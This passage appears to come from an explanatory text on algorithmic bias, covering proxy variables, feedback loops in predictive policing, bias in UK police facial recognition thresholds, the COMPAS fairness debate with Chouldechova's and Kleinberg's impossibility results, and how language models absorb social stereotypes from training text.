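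Suppose that 500 men and 500 women, all equally qualified, once applied for a job, and that recruiters hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. Suppose also that 60% of the women and 10% of the men mentioned a certain hobby. Recruiters then hired 40 of the 350 applicants with the hobby, or 11.4%, and 110 of the 650 without it, or 16.9%. A model that has the hobby but not the sex among its inputs will mark the hobby down, although it has nothing to do with the job. The average score comes to 13.6% for women and 16.4% for men, so over a quarter of the old 10-point gap has survived the deletion. When sex alone influenced the past decisions, as here, the rule is

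$$\text{gap in scores} = \text{gap in past decisions} \times (\bar{p}_{\text{men}} - \bar{p}_{\text{women}})$$

where *p̄* is the average probability of being a man that the remaining inputs imply, taken over the men and over the women. If two unrelated hobbies split the sexes in this way, the model would restore 45% of the gap. With five, it would restore 73%.

An organisation can also use a proxy on purpose. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how a firm that wanted to avoid an ethnic group could select by postcode instead.

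A score may correlate with race or sex without being a disguised measure of it, because past inequality can also affect the outcome the model is meant to predict. Coston therefore proposes a relative test, which checks whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts an outcome it should not predict. The test uses a reserved group of people to convert the finished score into a separate probability for each outcome. It then measures how far each probability was from the truth for everyone else in the test data. The score passes if the errors are reliably larger for the outcome it should not predict. A score may fail because it is at fault or because the sample is too small to show a difference.

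Coston tried this on a model that predicts whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median, from an admission test and earlier grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best predicted of four outcomes for 91% of the people. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93% of the people in the data are white. A constant guess of "93% likely to be white" is therefore close to the truth for most of them, while no constant guess does well on grades that split the class in half. A score that carried no information could fail in the same way. The area under the curve is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the grades that the model was trained to predict.

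The same test did not show that COMPAS, the reoffending score ProPublica had investigated, predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. The area under the curve was 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25.

### When the records show where the police looked

Another problem with using re-arrest as a label is that police record only some offences, and the share varies from place to place. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 commit an offence each year. Police record 40% of the offences in district A and 80% in district B.

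| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| True offence rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of offences recorded | 40% | 80% |
| Recorded offence rate | 4% | 8% |

A model trained on these records will rate residents of district B as twice as risky as residents of district A. If its developer checks it against the next year's records, they will again show 4% and 8%, and the model will appear perfectly calibrated. More records of the same kind would only make the developer more confident. Finding the mistake requires a measure of offending that does not come from the police.

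Researchers have found such measures for a few offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study in Seattle that used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did, because the police concentrated on certain places. Another study they cite used the movement of mobile phones to measure how fast people drove, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding.

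Uneven recording also changes what a criminal record means. In the example, a person with two recorded offences has committed about five if they live in district A, but only two or three if they live in district B. If past behaviour is a guide, the person from B is less likely to offend again. But a model that uses addresses will rate the person from B as the higher risk, because people in B are more likely to have their next offence recorded.

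Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the recorded one, *X* the inputs already in the model and *Z* a candidate for addition. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out gives better predictions of *Y* whenever

$$E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] \quad \text{and} \quad E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]$$

have opposite signs. In words, among people who are alike in *X*, the new input goes with more recorded offences but fewer real ones, or the reverse. A developer can calculate the second quantity from the records. The first involves the true outcome, so it usually has to rest on an assumption about how the records came about.

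In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" that the department had drawn up by analysing location and arrest data. Lum and Isaac (2016) describe his case in *To predict and serve?*, where they use a simulation to examine how such data affect a predictive system.

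### The Oakland simulation

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can send patrols there. One of the best-known products, PredPol, borrows its method from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded incident raises the expected rate nearby for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. For district *r* on day *t*, the predicted rate is

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

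where *μ* is the district's background rate, *tᵢ* the time of each earlier incident, *θ* the strength of the aftershocks and *ω* the speed at which they fade. The formula contains no personal information, and PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral for that reason. But its only evidence of crime is the incidents that reached the police.

Lum and Isaac studied drug offences in Oakland, California, because a national health survey provided an independent estimate of drug use. They applied the survey's results to a synthetic population that matched the city's residents to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

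The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it would have marked for extra patrols. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about the same.

Up to this point the patrols had no effect on the data. For the last step, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers find more crime where they spend more time. Whenever the algorithm targeted a square, they added 20% to the crimes observed there and included the extra crimes in the data for the following days. The predicted rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere, although the underlying crime had not changed.

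The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not use any of PredPol's actual predictions. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported the company's objection that it does not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but in making it the company also concedes that selective records would be a problem. Others objected that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where the offences happen. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing. She added that the feedback in the last step does not depend on the map. The feedback does depend on the 20%, which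 was assumed rather than measured.

### How a small difference runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of the loop that is simple enough for a proof. One officer patrols two districts, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the proportion of each color represents that district's share of the crime recorded so far.

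Each morning the officer draws a ball from the urn, puts it back and goes to the district that matches its colour. If the officer finds an offence there, the urn gets one more ball of that colour. If not, nothing changes. The district with more balls gets more visits, so it also has more chances to gain balls.

Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate. The officer should end up dividing the time equally, but never learns that the rates are the same, and the proportions settle at a random value that depends on the starting balls in the urn. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every division from all A to all B is equally likely.

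Suppose a model sends an officer to neighbourhood A or B each day, with odds set by the offences recorded in each. A visit to A turns up an offence 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, so patrols in proportion to crime would go to B on 52% of days. If the officer starts by dividing visits equally, B produces 52% of the finds and its share of the recorded offences grows. B then gets more than half of the visits and an even larger share of the next finds. Ensign and colleagues proved that this process stops only when every patrol goes to B.

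The proof describes the long run but gives no time scale. If the urn starts with many balls of each colour in equal numbers, the number of balls for A must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B gets 90% of the visits, a point no police force would ever reach. The loop runs much faster in a system that discards old data, because each new find has more weight, and PredPol trains on a limited period. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. According to the survey estimates, one district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending it all of them.

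Crimes that residents report slow the loop down, since reports also come from districts where no officer is present. Under the researchers' formula, the same district would get about 60% of the patrols, only 3 points too many, if reports matched the true crime rates and counted as much as the crimes patrols find. However, when the researchers simulated PredPol itself instead of the urn, the loop seemed to persist even with many reports.

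Crime reports are also a biased measure, because people in some districts call the police less often. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the actual amount of crime. The simulation did not include patrols, so the error came from the records alone.

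### Evidence from real cities

A police force without such software still has to decide where to patrol, often from the same records, so the software should be compared with the older method. In a trial in Los Angeles, PredPol's founders compared days on which the algorithm chose 20 hotspots with days on which human analysts did. They found that the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. The trial is better evidence than a simulation of what happens when officers follow the predictions. But as Semsar and colleagues note, it did not examine where the software sends patrols after long use. It also doesn't show that either method was fair, since the analysts and the algorithm could share the same bias.

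Semsar and colleagues compared predictive policing with hot spots policing over a longer period, simulating 300 days in Baltimore. Hot spots policing uses simple statistics to send officers where most crime has occurred. Both methods developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the more biased method in a longer run. In some cases the patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. A loop amplifies whatever imbalance the local records contain, so a study of one city cannot show which group will be harmed in another.

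Researchers have documented uneven enforcement in the field, as with the speeding tickets, but the evidence that software makes it worse over time comes mostly from simulations. They still need to measure how many extra offences officers record because a prediction sent them somewhere. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which uses a knife-crime model of West Midlands Police in England as an example, lists additional "opportunist" arrests among the risks of mapping hotspots. The 20% in the Oakland simulation represents such arrests.

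### Discounting finds and checking at random

Ensign and colleagues propose breaking the loop by discarding some finds before the model learns from them. The more often the system sends police to a district, the larger the share of that district's finds it should ignore. Suppose districts A and B both have a 10% crime rate, and over 1,000 days the officer spends 900 in A and 100 in B. The officer finds 90 offences in A and 10 in B. If the system drops 90% of the finds from A and 10% of those from B, it keeps 9 from each, and the districts correctly look the same.

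This works for unequal rates too. If *p* is the share of patrols that go to A, the chance of keeping a find on a given day is

$$p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p) \ \text{ for A}, \qquad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p \ \text{ for B}$$

where *λ* is the chance of finding an offence on a visit. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same in both, so the finds that remain are in proportion to the true rates. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. In the Oakland simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right division, though PredPol's predictions still fluctuated a good deal. A police force would not have to change the software, only the data it feeds in.

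However, the force would have to know which records came from patrols and which from residents, because only the patrol finds need discounting. The method also assumes that officers find and record crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail otherwise. Once every patrol goes to one district, there are also no patrol finds from the other to weigh.

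Random checks avoid that last problem. If chance alone decides where the officer goes each day, the finds reflect the true rates and no loop can form. Few organisations would give up targeting altogether, but they can choose a small share of their checks at random and use those to train or test the model. Britain's welfare department does this when it mixes requests that its advances model rated low-risk into the referrals. The same approach helps wherever making a decision prevents people from finding out whether it was wrong. For example, an employer can find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job only by hiring a few of them.

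Such evidence is hard to gather. A force would need about 15,000 random visits to each district to have an 80% chance of telling the 10% district from the 11% one by the usual statistical standard. Each random check also takes an official away from a more promising case and troubles somebody who is probably innocent, though random selection spreads that burden evenly. When labels are hard to obtain, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small part of the population. Even if that sample is too small to train a model, it can show which inputs make the predictions worse.

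Random selection can remove bias only from the choice of whom to check. If officers still overlook more offences in district A than in district B during the random visits, the new data will contain the same false difference as the old data.

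## Why one threshold for everyone gives unequal errors

Applying one threshold to everybody produces equal error rates only if the scores are distributed in the same way in every group. This is rare, so a policy that seems to treat everybody alike usually produces unequal errors. Suppose a fraud model gives honest claims an average score of 40 in group A and 45 in group B, and the scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.

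| Threshold | Honest claims flagged, group A | Honest claims flagged, group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points | 1.9 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| 70 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.5 points | 4.6 |

At a threshold of 60, the model flags honest claimants from group B almost three times as often as those from the other group, although the two groups' average scores are only half a standard deviation apart. The error rates can differ even when the averages are equal. If group B's scores also averaged 40 but had a standard deviation of 12, the same threshold would flag 4.8% of its honest claims.

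Score distributions differ between groups for two main reasons. A model may be worse at telling people apart in one group, as in the face searches that British police run. Or the outcome it predicts may be more common in one group, at least in the records, as re-arrest is among defendants in American courts. Better software could close the gap in face searches, but no imperfect score can close the gap in the courts on every measure at once.

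### A search through 180,000 faces

Police start with a picture of someone they cannot name, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell. Software compares it with custody photographs, taken after arrests, in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million of these photographs and police run around 25,000 searches a month. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above a threshold as candidates. A trained operator and then an investigating officer review the candidates before anyone acts.

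In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reports its test of this software, which is made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, some from agencies for actors and film extras and some from the police cadets. Each volunteer had posed for a custody-style picture and for others taken with a smartphone and an ordinary camera, and all but one had also taken selfies. The laboratory added pictures of the volunteers to about 180,000 real custody images from London, with about 30,000 images of each sex for Asian, Black and white people.

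It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's custody-style picture in the database, where the software should have found it. It ran another 3,914 with no picture of the volunteer in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was the wrong person.

When the volunteer was in the database, the right photograph came top in all but three searches, whatever the person's ethnicity or sex. Ranking faces is therefore not the weak point, at least with good pictures. But the software will rank somebody first even when the person police want has never been arrested, and only a threshold can stop it from returning that stranger. The results by threshold were as follows:

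| Threshold | Correctly found: everyone | Correctly found: Black men | False positives: everyone | False positives: Black women | False positives: Black men | False positives: white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
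| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software failed to find 17% of the Black men it should have found, about twice the overall share. At 0.8 it found nearly everyone, but it returned a wrong person in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, against 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for white people. The rate of such errors was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

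Black women and Black men had opposite problems, which a breakdown by ethnicity alone would have hidden. At a threshold of 0.8, the combined false positive rate for Black people was 5.5%, which greatly understates the rate for women and overstates it for men. At 0.9, the software found 86.9% of Black people, compared with 91.3% of white people and 97.9% of Asian people, and the lower rate for Black people is statistically significant. The further difference between Black men and Black women at that threshold could just barely be due to chance.

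False positives are more common for Black women than for white women, but the multiple that journalists often repeat, almost 100, is uncertain. The standard error of the 0.04% rate for white people is as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if the rate came from a single false match. In that case, one or two more false matches would have cut the multiple to a half or a third.

False matches can still happen at a threshold of 0.9, even though the test found none. A test of this size would probably have found none even if the true rate were one in 13,000 searches. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so a stranger's face has about a hundred times as many chances to match. If false matches grow in proportion, a rate of one in 13,000 becomes about one in 120.

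### The person at risk is in the database

A false match harms someone whose custody photograph is in the database, because that person may become a suspect. The person in the submitted picture stays unidentified and is not harmed. For example, if a camera films a woman who has never been arrested, the software may return the photograph of another woman who has been.

That second woman's risk depends partly on how easily the software confuses faces like hers. It also depends on how often police search for people who look like her, because most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the submitted picture. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the effect by reweighting its searches at a threshold of 0.7. The middle columns of this table show who came up as the top false candidate, and the last is worked out from the arrest counts that the laboratory used:

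| | Share of top false candidates if police search for all six groups equally | Share if searches follow arrests | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Asian men | 19% | 27% | 7% |
| Black women | 37% | 9% | 1% |
| Black men | 12% | 16% | 9% |
| White women | 8% | 14% | 13% |
| White men | 4% | 29% | 69% |

When the mix of people searched for matches the mix of people arrested, white men become the most frequent false candidates, although the software confuses them least. Black women's share of false candidates drops from 37% to 9%. The share of searches that return anybody also falls, from 34% to 13%, so a Black woman in the database would come up about a tenth as often as before. The laboratory concluded that who is searched for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

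The algorithm still contributes to the unequal errors in the arrest scenario. Black women account for 1% of the searches but 9% of the false candidates, and Asian men for 7% of the searches but 27% of the false candidates. Arrest figures also depend on where police look for crime, so even an algorithm with the same error rate for every group would expose some groups to more false matches.

### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

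Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council restored the old threshold the following month.

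At 25,000 searches a month, that drop means about 3,500 searches return a possible match instead of 14,000. Each lost match was either a culprit police would now fail to name or an innocent person they would now leave alone. The documents, as Wilding and Boffey report them, do not give the proportion of each.

In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removed every false positive and only 8% of the true matches. If police searches behaved the same way, the 14% of searches that still returned a possible match would all have found the right person, and the old threshold would have added only one more true match per hundred searches. About 40 of the 56 possible matches per hundred searches at the old threshold would then have contained only strangers. This estimate probably undercounts the true matches at the old threshold. Police often have only a blurred or badly lit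 picture, and a true match with a blurred picture gets a low score, so the higher threshold may have lost them many real suspects. Following up a sample of the lost matches would have shown how many were true.

Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public from people who could do harm, DESIblitz reported. She added that the council had reissued its training and was confident that human checks would catch the errors. Her argument about protecting the public is serious if many of the lost matches were real, since unidentified violent offenders also have victims. But police knew when they made the choice which groups would get more of the false matches.

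Few outsiders could have challenged the choice of threshold. One chief constable sets it for all forces, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, first heard of the bias in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

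The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey what the current threshold is. The Home Office states that at the police setting the software returns the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. The software needed a threshold of around 0.8 or lower to achieve this in the laboratory's test, so the police threshold may also be in that range. At those thresholds, the test found a false positive rate of about 10% or more for Black women.

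By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, also knew of no individual case of harm but attributed this to "luck" rather than "design". A year later, inspectors warned that some investigators act on matches without making enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

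### Fewer false alerts, shared out less evenly

According to the police documents, the higher threshold reduced the effect of the bias. The National Physical Laboratory writes that a higher threshold increases the relative imbalance between groups. Both are correct. As the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the difference between the false positive rates of Black and white women shrank from 57 percentage points to 10, while the ratio of the two rates grew from about 5 to nearly 100.

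The invented fraud model at the start of this section behaves in the same way, and the normal distribution shows why. If both groups file the same number of honest claims, then at any given score *s*

$$\frac{\text{honest claims from B}}{\text{honest claims from A}} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_B-\mu_A)(s-m)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *μ* is a group's average score, *σ* the standard deviation and *m* the midpoint between the two averages. The expression grows without limit as *s* rises. With averages of 45 and 40 and a standard deviation of 10, every 10 extra points multiply it by 1.65. A stricter threshold discards the scores at which the groups are most alike and keeps those at which they differ most. This depends on the shape of the distributions. If the scores tailed off exponentially at the same rate in both groups, the ratio would stay constant however strict the threshold became.

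*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) demonstrates the effect by applying an invented screening system to real data. The system checks 30,162 people from an American census dataset for 15 characteristics, such as high income, self-employment, long working hours and foreign birth, and flags anyone with at least a certain number of them. Pollanen counts everyone as innocent, so every flag is a false alert.

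Men in the census category "Asian-Pacific Islander" had 3.7 of the characteristics on average, and Black women had 1.5. With a threshold of three characteristics, the system flagged 69.6% of these men and 16.9% of the women, a ratio of 4. With a threshold of five, it flagged 34.3% and 2.2%, a ratio of 16. With a threshold of seven, it flagged 7.7% and 0.1%, a ratio of 107. The last ratio is unreliable, because 0.1% of the 1,399 Black women in the data is one person, but the ratio had grown at every step before that. Which group is flagged most often depends on the choice of characteristics, many of which are signs of a well-paid job, so the order of the groups has no significance here.

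Pollanen concludes that only equal surveillance, not a different threshold, can remove such a disparity. This is right about the ratio but leaves out how many people each threshold harms. Raising the threshold from three characteristics to seven spares 62 out of every 100 men in the most exposed group and 17 out of every 100 women in the least exposed. The stricter rule helps the group with the higher error rate far more, even though the ratio makes that group look worse off than before.

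An office should therefore use the difference to assess how many extra people its system harms, and the ratio to assess how unevenly the harm falls. If it publishes only one, it can choose whichever makes its threshold look better.

### COMPAS and two ideas of equal treatment

The Home Office says it has bought a new face algorithm that can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. Better software would not be enough to fix COMPAS, which rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. American judges use it in decisions on bail and sometimes on sentences, and parole boards use similar tools.

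ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted a medium or high score, meaning 5 or more, as a prediction of reoffending. Their main figures, published in 2016, were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
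| Flagged, among those not re-arrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those re-arrested (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Re-arrested, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the wrongful flags in the second row and the opposite error in the third, where white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have been rated low-risk. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied that the last row is the fair comparison because flagged defendants had about the same chance of re-arrest whatever their race, so the score was equally predictive for both groups.

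A small example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a score takes only two values, 20% and 60%, and is perfectly calibrated, so in each group 20% of the people with the lower score and 60% of those with the higher score are arrested again. The court flags everyone with the higher score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 60% | 750 | 250 |
| People with a score of 20% | 250 | 750 |
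| Re-arrested in total | 500 | 300 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 = 60% | 100 of 700 = 14% |
| Miss rate | 50 of 500 = 10% | 150 of 300 = 50% |

The score means the same in both groups, and the court uses the same threshold. Group A still has four times the false positive rate of group B, and group B has five times the miss rate of group A. ProPublica found a weaker form of this pattern. More members of group A have the higher score, so more of them are above the threshold, including more people who will never be arrested again.

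### Why both cannot be equal

One might hope that a cleverer score could equalise everything. Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that it cannot, using only the definitions of the error rates:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate, and *p* is the group's base rate, here the share of its members who are arrested again. PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision. FNR is the false negative rate, or miss rate.

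The formula comes from counting correct and wrong flags in a group of *N* people. The system correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) of them. PPV is the fraction of flags that are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who are not arrested again gives the false positive rate.

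Now suppose that precision is 0.6 and the miss rate 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags) | 200 | 120 |
| Not re-arrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

When base rates differ, equal precision and equal miss rates produce unequal false positive rates. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17% as well requires changing at least one of the other two measures. If its miss rate stays at 40%, its precision must rise to 78%, so a flag no longer means the same in both groups. If its precision stays at 60%, its miss rate must rise to 74%. All three measures can be equal only when the base rates are equal or the system never flags anyone wrongly. COMPAS is far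 from meeting the second condition. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites research that found its predictions are right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as those of people with no expertise in criminal justice.

COMPAS had an overall precision of 61% and a miss rate of 37%. With these values for both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of about 42% for Black and 26% for white defendants, because their base rates differ. That gap is 16 points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica measured, so most of the disparity would have remained in any score of this quality that met Northpointe's standard and had the same miss rate for both groups.

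Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). Their proof is about the scores themselves, so it applies wherever the threshold is set. They require the scores to be calibrated in each group. They also require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who are arrested again, and likewise among people who are not.

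If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. That average combines *s*₁, the average score of those arrested again, with *s*₀, the average score of the rest:

$$p = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_0 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-s_1)$$

If *s*₁ is 0.6 in both groups, *s*₀ must be 0.40 at a base rate of 50% and 0.17 at a base rate of 30%. The two values of *s*₀ can be equal only if the base rates are equal or *s*₁ is 1, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

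### The argument over which measure matters

ProPublica compared the scores of defendants who had the same outcome, such as those who did not reoffend, while Northpointe compared how often defendants with the same score reoffended. ProPublica's comparison matters to a defendant who will not reoffend because it gives the chance of being wrongly held. A judge cannot know which defendants those are and sees only the score.

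The case for calibration is that it lets a judge read a score the same way for every defendant. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge who ignored race would misjudge one of them. Equal false positive rates usually require a different threshold for each group, so the court would detain one defendant and release another with the same risk because of their race. American lawyers would recognise that as disparate treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whose work Cofone and Khern-am-nuai discuss, add that separate thresholds reduce public safety, because the court would release some people who pose a higher risk than others it detains. They attribute the disparity in COMPAS partly to Black defendants having more prior arrests, which predict re-arrest.

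False positive rates have another weakness as evidence of bias, which is that they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose police arrested another 500 low-risk people from group A in the two-score example, all with a score of 20%. Of these, 400 would not be arrested again, and the group's false positive rate would fall from 60% to 33%, even though nobody already in the group would be treated differently.

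Calibration ensures that a score means the same thing for every group, but a calibrated score can still ignore what distinguishes a low-risk person from the rest of their group. In the same example, a developer could give everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 30%. Both scores are calibrated because they match the groups' true base rates. With a threshold of 40%, the court would then detain everyone in group A and no one in group B, purely because of their group.

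It is useful for a judge to know that a flag is equally reliable for both groups, but this doesn't show that the system is fair. Any assessment of fairness should also consider the harm that follows a flag. People wrongly flagged by COMPAS can lose their liberty, so it is hard to dismiss the gap between wrongful flag rates of 45% and 23% as a statistical artefact, even if base rates explain much of it.

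Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested COMPAS for bias by comparing scores instead of error rates. They used ProPublica's data to compare the scores of Black defendants with those of other defendants who were similar in characteristics such as age and criminal history. One of their methods gives more weight to kinds of people who are rare in one of the groups, and another discards people who have no close counterpart. Black defendants scored higher than similar people under every method, by 12% to 19%. For Hispanic defendants the difference was 5% to 9%.

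They describe this as the effect of race itself on the score. That may be too strong, because the comparison can hold constant only what the data record. An unrecorded difference in housing or employment, for example, would look like an effect of race. Still, people with similar recorded histories also got different scores, which answers the objection that ProPublica's result merely reflects different criminal histories.

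They also argue that reducing false positives does not have to mean releasing more dangerous people. Several models can often be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, so a court may be able to find one with fewer false positives and no increase in misses. This is consistent with Chouldechova's proof. A better model can lower every group's false positive rate, but it cannot make all three measures equal across groups as long as base rates differ and some flags are wrong.

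### If the base rates are wrong

The base rates of 51% and 39%, which the argument so far takes at face value, count arrests. An arrest depends on police attention as well as on behaviour, as the example of the two districts with different recording rates showed. This is Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main objection to Northpointe's defenders. They know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and point out that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested.

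The proofs hold for any outcome, including a badly measured one. If the groups' true rates of reoffending are equal, a score could in principle have equal precision and equal error rates when checked against real offences. A developer who has only arrest records could not tell, because the base rates in those records would still differ and the measures would still conflict.

Mismeasurement also undermines calibration. In the two-score example, the records show that 500 people in group A and 300 in group B reoffended. Suppose that 500 people in each group actually reoffended, but police caught all of them in group A and only 60% in group B, regardless of their scores. Then, among people with a score of 20%, 20% of group A and 33% of group B actually reoffended. Among those with a score of 60%, 60% of group A and everyone in group B did. As with the two districts, no one could detect this from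 the records alone.

In that case ProPublica's measure would also be misleading. Everyone counted in group B's 14% false positive rate did reoffend but was not caught, so the group's true rate is zero, while group A's remains 60%, and the true gap is larger than the recorded one. If police had instead overlooked more offences in group A, the recorded gap would have been too large. Nobody knows how far Broward County's re-arrest records differ from actual reoffending.

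## Prejudice learned by language models

COMPAS and the hospital algorithm learned from records of the outcome they were built to predict. A language model such as GPT or Claude learns mostly from general text, and an organisation then tells it in plain words to screen job applications or assess emergency patients. In doing so, the model applies whatever associations it picked up from the text. The organisation often has no record of correct decisions to check the model's decisions against.

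### How text becomes a judgement of people

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. If "she" follows "nurse" in 80 of every 100 passages where a pronoun comes next, the model does best by giving "she" a probability of about 80%. It also learns similar internal representations for words that appear in similar contexts. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that much simpler models, built only on which words occur together, show associations like those psychologists measure in people. A model can learn to associate engineering with men because texts about engineers mostly mention men, even if no text says that women make poor engineers.

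The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and avoid offensive statements. A rater who sees a model insult women will mark the answer down. But a salary estimate of $80,000 for a woman looks harmless, and a rater would have to compare it with the estimate for an otherwise identical man to notice anything wrong. This is probably one reason a model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still act on it.

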